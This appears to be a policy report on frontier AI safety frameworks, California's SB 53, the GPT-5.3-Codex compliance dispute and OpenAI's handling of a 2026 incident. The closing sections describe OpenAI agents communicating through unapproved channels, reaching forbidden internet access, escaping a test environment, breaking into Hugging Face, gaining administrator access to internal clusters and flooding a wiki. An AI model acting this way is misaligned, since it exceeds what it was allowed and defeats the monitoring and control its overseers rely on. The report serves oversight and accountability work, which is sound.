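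One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 should be a C. The institute evidently rounds down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for a 2.66, which is closer to a B-.

Eight of the nine companies scored higher on Information Sharing than overall, and Meta got the same grade for both. The difference was largest among the failing companies and the top three. Companies did much worse on Existential Safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade in that category was D+, and six companies failed. Companies seem to find it easier to disclose their safety practices than to make them adequate.

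The Information Sharing grade measures more than openness about models. Two of its ten indicators cover whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave. Anthropic was the only company to publish both. Other indicators record whether a company signed the Seoul commitments or the EU's code of practice, and how it lobbied on AI laws. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that told the public everything about its models could still lose credit for disagreeing with that statement.

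The survey also makes the grades harder to interpret. The five companies that answered it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places. Their answers gave the reviewers evidence they could not find elsewhere, such as details of whistleblower policies. Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, so the survey could easily have decided their order. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition in which it stopped answering. But the reviewers also had more serious complaints about xAI, including the reported use of its Grok model to create sexual images of minors, and readers cannot tell from the published grades how much each factor contributed to the fall. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers also cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

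The institute is also not a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. When its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results, he said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". These views probably influenced which domains the institute chose. Leaving out Existential Safety would raise Anthropic's overall grade to a B- and OpenAI's to a C+, but would keep the top four in the same order. The institute's priorities therefore affect the grades more than the ranking at the top.

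Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights. It argued that customers can add the controls they need to such models and outsiders can examine them. This is a fair point about some safeguards, but Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and outsiders cannot learn from the weights which dangers it tests for or what would make it withhold a model. Mistral also had not released the weights of the flagship model that Stanford's researchers assessed for the 2025 Transparency Index.

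SaferAI also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but its grades are not fully independent of the institute's. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, so some of the same errors could affect both sets of grades. SaferAI also has its own conflict of interest, since it helped G42 write the framework that came third with 24%. Both organisations publish the evidence for their judgements, so a reader who distrusts a grade can examine the company's text.

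### The weakened promises to pause

A company that promises to pause commits not to go further with a dangerous model until it has certain safeguards. It can weaken this promise by dropping the commitment to stop or by requiring weaker safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that companies increasingly judged their risks against their competitors'. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows the change most clearly.

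| Version | When Anthropic could relax its own requirements |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments |
| October 2024, kept in May 2025 | When another developer had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards; Anthropic would then call for US regulation |
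| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own, and whether it considers pausing depends on its competitors |

In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its safety framework, Anthropic argued that if a competitor already offered the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards, relaxing its own safeguards would add only a "small" amount of risk. It published a long explanation with the 2026 version. One argument for such flexibility is that a rigid commitment to stop when a danger is found gives a company a reason not to find one, which can distort its assessment of risk.

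OpenAI's first framework had no similar clause, but OpenAI added one in April 2025. It reasoned that it could do less to reduce the total risk if a competitor lacked comparable safeguards. It also promised to announce any change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its own precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September, but still allowed itself weaker security for a model if publicly available models with weaker security were at least as capable. Williams and colleagues add that safeguards take time and money, a motive that none of the companies states in its framework.

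The companies' argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. A terrorist who can get the same help from an unprotected model will use that one, so a second company gains little by guarding its own. The argument is much weaker for accidents. Williams and colleagues point out, for example, that harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people using a poorly protected model, so each company that relaxes its safeguards adds to the total. The same applies to models that escape their developers' control. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two independent ones have almost a 2% chance (1 − 0.99²).

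To use these clauses well, a company must also know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its hidden safeguards work. In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stronger protections, though it applied them anyway. A company that cannot confidently assess its own model will have more trouble assessing someone else's. Mistakes could also accumulate. If each company accepts 10% more risk than the one before, believing the difference is too small to matter, the risk more than doubles after eight steps (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its competitor would prevent this if OpenAI judged the competitor correctly, but its safeguards could still fall almost to the level of the least careful company.

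By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, did so at the same time under terms everyone could verify. They had not defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge. The institute's reviewers want each company to promise to stop regardless of what its competitors do. A pause by one company would achieve less than a joint one and might help a less careful competitor take the lead, but if every company waits for the others, none of them will pause.

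### What publication achieved

Because the old and new versions were public, Williams and colleagues could compare their exact wording, and critics could respond to Anthropic's public explanation. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision was harder to interpret because SaferAI found no published reasons for several changes. The company had previously named the internal councils that would review its decisions, but the revision referred only to an "appropriate governance function". It also dropped doubling the rate of progress as an example of AI substantially speeding up AI research. The company may have had good reasons for both changes or kept the old rules in private, but readers could see only that the text had become less specific.

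Criticism had no visible effect on the promises. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework and kept its overall C+ from the previous winter. A company that already ranks first has little reason to restore a promise that its competitors have also weakened. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, but gave no example of a changed policy. California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex involves that requirement.

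Even a strong, unchanged framework is useful only if the company follows it. SaferAI scored only the written commitments, so it may have underrated companies that do more than they promise and overrated those that do less. xAI's record shows how far practice can differ from commitments. In February 2025, the company published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. It did not publish a model card at the time, although it had committed to sharing its test results. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the cyber thresholds. Outsiders could find this out only because xAI had published the draft.

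The Future of Life Institute also considered companies' conduct, but it relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers. It had to assume that official statements were true. Relying on what companies disclose can make an open company look worse than a secretive one. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the institute criticised it for leaving that period largely unassessed. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have waited just as long.

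## California's disclosure law and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state seek fines if they don't follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A month later, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Most of the evidence came from documents OpenAI had published, but no outside body was responsible for deciding before the release whether it complied with the law.

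### The case for disclosure first

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models' risks and add reasonable safeguards before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have banned models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state agency to oversee developers. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

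*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind the law. AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own ways of managing risk. Lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may lock in methods that don't work, while rules made too late may follow a disaster. The answer is to make companies disclose how they manage risks and what they find, so that government bodies can verify their claims and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better laws.

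This is a reasonable way to start, since a disclosure rule is much easier to revise than a ban. But it depends on someone verifying what companies disclose, and SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a model or order a test. The state can sue a company for a false statement, but first it has to learn that the statement was false. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Some of the report's writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives companies' reports under the law, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

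### The duties in the statute

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

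| What the developer must provide | Which developers | Deadline | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework | Large | Yearly review; material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By release | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played | Large | By release | The public |
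| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| A report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | The same office, in confidence |
| A warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

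All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The flattery that OpenAI accidentally trained into ChatGPT in 2025 would fall well outside this definition.

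The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard. A company can therefore publish a weak framework, as long as it follows it. It can also weaken a strong framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. Google DeepMind did less than this for several of the changes it made to its framework in September 2025.

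A developer can use a system card as its report on a new model, but the report is due only when the developer makes the model available to outsiders. Developers therefore don't have to tell the public about models that only their staff use. They send summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they have removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

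Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

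Only the last of these covers a near miss. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it did not trigger any of the law's disclosure rules. Wiener called the omission a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that even when a company must report an incident, state laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep.

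Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. A court can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making materially false or misleading statements, or breaking its own framework. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that misreads its own framework.

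### Whistleblowers and the late amendments

SB 53 does not let officials inspect models, so they depend heavily on insiders to tell them when a company's documents are wrong. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the disclosure rules, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or certain colleagues. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee who used it monthly updates on any investigation.

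The San Francisco Public Press compared the final law with earlier drafts, which had protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 restricted protection to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The final version also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped outside auditing. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower protection, saying companies feared losing trade secrets.

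The law protects employees who report a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe it poses a danger. It also protects those who report a breach of the disclosure rules, even if the breach has harmed nobody. The newspaper therefore overstates one of its criticisms when it reports that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, the law protects employees only after somebody has been hurt.

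SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee is a more serious weakness. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation of the law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. The general law does not protect contractors at all, although AI companies often hire them for red-teaming. A red-teaming contractor could be among the first to discover something alarming and have no protection under either law. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that SB 53 leaves remedies unclear, which will make lawsuits slow and expensive even for the employees it covers.

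### What OpenAI promised for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated February 5, describes it as the first model that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had tested it on hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks against simulated networks. It succeeded in 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. Because the new model passed the company's warning levels on all three tests, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High threshold and applied the rating as a precaution.

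OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets several requirements for models rated High for cybersecurity. The disputed one calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's deleted pledge, said OpenAI had not put them in place, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, February 10, 2026).

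OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It had already written in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI explained that it had intended to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

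### Testing the two readings

The Midas Project's reading fits the wording of the requirement, which mentions internal deployment but not autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from 2025, had said well before the dispute that this was probably what the rule meant. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the text seemed unambiguous to him. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed.

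OpenAI's reading has some support in the next column of the same table, which describes the risks the safeguards address. One risk is that attackers will use the model to automate more cyberattacks. The other is that a model could get past OpenAI's restrictions and monitoring. The framework already introduced this second risk, before the dispute, with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Safeguards against misalignment mainly address the second risk, so it would make sense to require them only for models that pose it.

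The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical abilities in any tracked category. If the entry applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, it already covers the combination that OpenAI says the cybersecurity rule is about, and the cybersecurity rule adds little. If it applies to every model rated High, OpenAI needed the report anyway. Neither interpretation helps OpenAI much, though the entry describes only a "potential" response and may not be a firm promise.

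Autonomy matters even on the Midas Project's reading, because the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the ways to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. OpenAI could have tried to meet the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to make a case for the model's safety before using it widely inside the company, whereas on OpenAI's own reading it could skip this step as long as it judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

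The evidence for that judgment was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. One outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks also supported it, as the model solved none of the challenges. But OpenAI also wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

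OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It gave the model a High cybersecurity rating because it could not rule out dangerous abilities, yet it treated the model as lacking autonomy although it had no robust way to rule out autonomy either. Equal caution about both would have required the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading, and it probably did not have them. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but not in real time, and it conceded that such monitoring was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

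The Midas Project has the better argument about the text, although OpenAI's account of what it meant is plausible. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the rule before the release and publishing its reasons. It promised to clarify the rule in future versions of the framework, but the old version was still current in June. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a company may benefit from its own unclear drafting.

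### No official answer

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty has followed. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but that suit concerned the Hugging Face attack and was brought under other laws.

A court might also have to decide whether SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework. That depends on whether OpenAI published the framework, on its own or as part of a longer document, to comply with the law. Nolan's February article treats OpenAI's commitments as legally binding, but Nolan's July article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), calls the framework voluntary. OpenAI did not raise the question of coverage in its reported reply.

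The July article appeared after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Even OpenAI's narrower reading would not excuse the lack of safeguards here. Several experts also thought that the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed, but noted that the wording was also open to dispute on this point. One route to Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this but promised a technical report.

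In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. This claim should be easier to settle than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

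### Rules that companies write for themselves

Gallagher argues that the dispute was a predictable result of letting companies write their own safety rules and judge whether they have followed them. A Google release the same month is another example. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On February 12, it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had conducted others. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains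 in its framework how it decides when a model qualifies.

Anthropic, by contrast, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises thus remained voluntary. The Attorney General could still argue that the older policy counts as a framework, since the statute defines one by its contents, not its title. But Anthropic's decision shows a drawback of penalising companies for breaking promises they are free not to make. Violations are easier to prove when promises are more specific, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less.

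The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is also small for companies of this size. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public judgment could damage a company's reputation, but a fine alone is unlikely to persuade anyone to delay a profitable release.

Many critics want California to require independent audits. SB 53 obliges a large developer to describe its approach to outside assessment and to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that outsiders took no part. OpenAI did much more than this minimum for GPT-5.3-Codex. Two outside organisations and the American and British governments' AI institutes tested the model and its safeguards, but none of them was responsible for judging whether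 OpenAI had followed its framework. Khari Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

Gallagher warns that audits will achieve little if the standards lack substance, since Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a document written to be easy to satisfy. Gallagher would like AI to have something similar to American financial reporting, where an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has defended SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to choose the best standards. Both could be right, because an expert board could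 update technical standards much faster than a legislature. The harder problem is finding enough experts who do not depend on the companies.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On August 21, 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Constantin, it wanted two changes. Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to keep models from circumventing internal controls.

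Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, suspects that such rules would also protect OpenAI from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he says that extra staff, technology and internal reviews would burden smaller developers more and could create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI made much the same point to Newsom in 2025, saying that large firms could absorb the cost of compliance but young companies often could not. It has since reported that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

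The suspicion is reasonable, but the law's existing thresholds limit the danger. A start-up that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties as a developer under SB 53, and one with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the heaviest duties and the fines. The proposal would protect OpenAI from small competitors only if California applied it to those competitors. Kimura also accepts that the new rules may be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

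Its proposal would close a gap, since SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. But the definition of an incident closely follows an event OpenAI had already disclosed. Neither change would give an outsider the power to resolve a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the three states' laws and finds that all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and a political group backed by technology investors had lobbied her to align it with SB 53. Hochul proposed a draft that copied SB 53 almost word for word, but the bill's sponsors kept stronger provisions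 on accountability and liability.

New York's RAISE Act requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper also notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, but New York's general employment law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That protection is broader than California's, which covers only certain safety staff when the danger breaks no law.

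The European Union goes further than any of the three states. Its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety framework since August 2025, and it also has a provision on AI literacy. A code of practice sets more detailed obligations for the companies that sign it. Its deadlines for reporting incidents, like California's, depend on the severity of the incident.

EU law differs from California's mainly in enforcement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for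 one violation. More importantly, the Commission can examine a model without waiting for a whistleblower or for the company to publish something incriminating. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, it could test for long-range autonomy itself, though it would face the same shortage of good tests as OpenAI.

The American state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Gallagher notes that the White House proposal contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress adopted the proposal as it stood, California could no longer require developers to follow their own frameworks, though Europe still would.

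## What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, so at first the company decided for itself what to disclose. It admitted responsibility a day after it linked its agents to the attack. It took another five weeks to reveal that its staff had seen warning signs beforehand, and outsiders exposed some related incidents before OpenAI did. California has since sued the company, alleging among other things that it has hidden most such incidents from the public.

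### Who knew what, and when

Most of what is known about OpenAI's staff before July 21 comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so outsiders largely have to rely on the company's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent communicating through an unapproved channel, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | After a security alert, OpenAI's responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
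| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline; it resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A third alert, about OpenAI's own systems, led it to start stopping the tests |
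| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its full account, and METR published an independent investigation |
| September 30 | California served OpenAI with a subpoena |
| November 16 | California sued |

OpenAI's July 17 inquiry suggests that the staff who sent it did not yet suspect their own agents, because a company trying to hide its part in an attack would have had little reason to draw attention to itself. But other staff had known for three weeks that agents in a cybersecurity test were misbehaving. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know that the agents were communicating with one another, although the June 27 responders had found this.

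Hugging Face made the connection easier by investigating quickly and well. A less skilled victim might have had no evidence to compare with OpenAI's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. When OpenAI got in touch on July 20 about some stolen credentials, Hugging Face could confirm that it had already replaced two of them and that an OpenAI server appeared in its own evidence.

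### From the first statement to the full account

OpenAI's first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), disclosed a good deal, given that the company had discovered its role the day before. It named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models involved, described the other as "an even more capable pre-release model" and said both had been running with reduced safeguards. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

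The statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of the July 19 alert. It left out the earlier alerts. OpenAI may not yet have understood how they were related, but its security team had dealt with the July 5 compromise and could have mentioned it.

Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack in late July. OpenAI contributed to it, but Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI's own update that week had seven bullet points. In one, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. It already knew that agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets. OpenAI was probably referring to harm to other companies, but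 few readers in July could have known that.

OpenAI's full account of August 26 consists of a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The summary mentions the observations of late May but omits the most damaging part of the report, the alert of June 27 and the advice to let the test continue. The summary is franker about the early signals, however. In it, OpenAI conceded that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", while in the report it wrote only that they "could have".

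The June 27 decision came two weeks before the attack. Stopping that test might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI interrupted its tests after July 5 and added protections, and the agents still got out again once the tests resumed. But if the leaders who approved the restart had known what the responders found in June, they would have had a good reason to wait.

OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from the attack to make the system better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour, so the result does not show how well it would catch new kinds of behaviour.

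### The terms of the METR investigation

OpenAI allowed three outsiders to examine how its agents had behaved, on terms described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back after they asked how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

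They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They warn that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They state at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

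An obvious objection is that the company under investigation set the scope, supplied the evidence and controlled what confidential material the public could see. The statement about redactions partly answers this, because readers at least know that the investigators do not think OpenAI seriously weakened their findings. But Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they were conscious that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Refusing payment does not remove that pressure. They say it affected their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but a reader cannot tell which sentences they softened.

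The investigation's scope is a more serious limitation. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the later breach of OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The agreed period began on June 26, the day before the first security alert in the table, but the investigators read almost no records from before July 7. Their questions were about the agents. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. But the METR investigation gives the public no independent account of why staff let a test continue on June 27, or why the responsible leaders did not learn on July 5 what staff already knew.

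An independent investigation into the root causes would begin with those decisions. The investigators would need to interview the staff on duty, read their messages, see the rules they were following, and have the right to publish conclusions that OpenAI disliked. Only a court or a regulator could obtain all this without the company's consent.

### The incidents that outsiders found

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They didn't need access to OpenAI's systems because the evidence was public and they knew how to read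 it.

The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters had reported that its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice that sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web adds that the episode did not fit neatly into either category.

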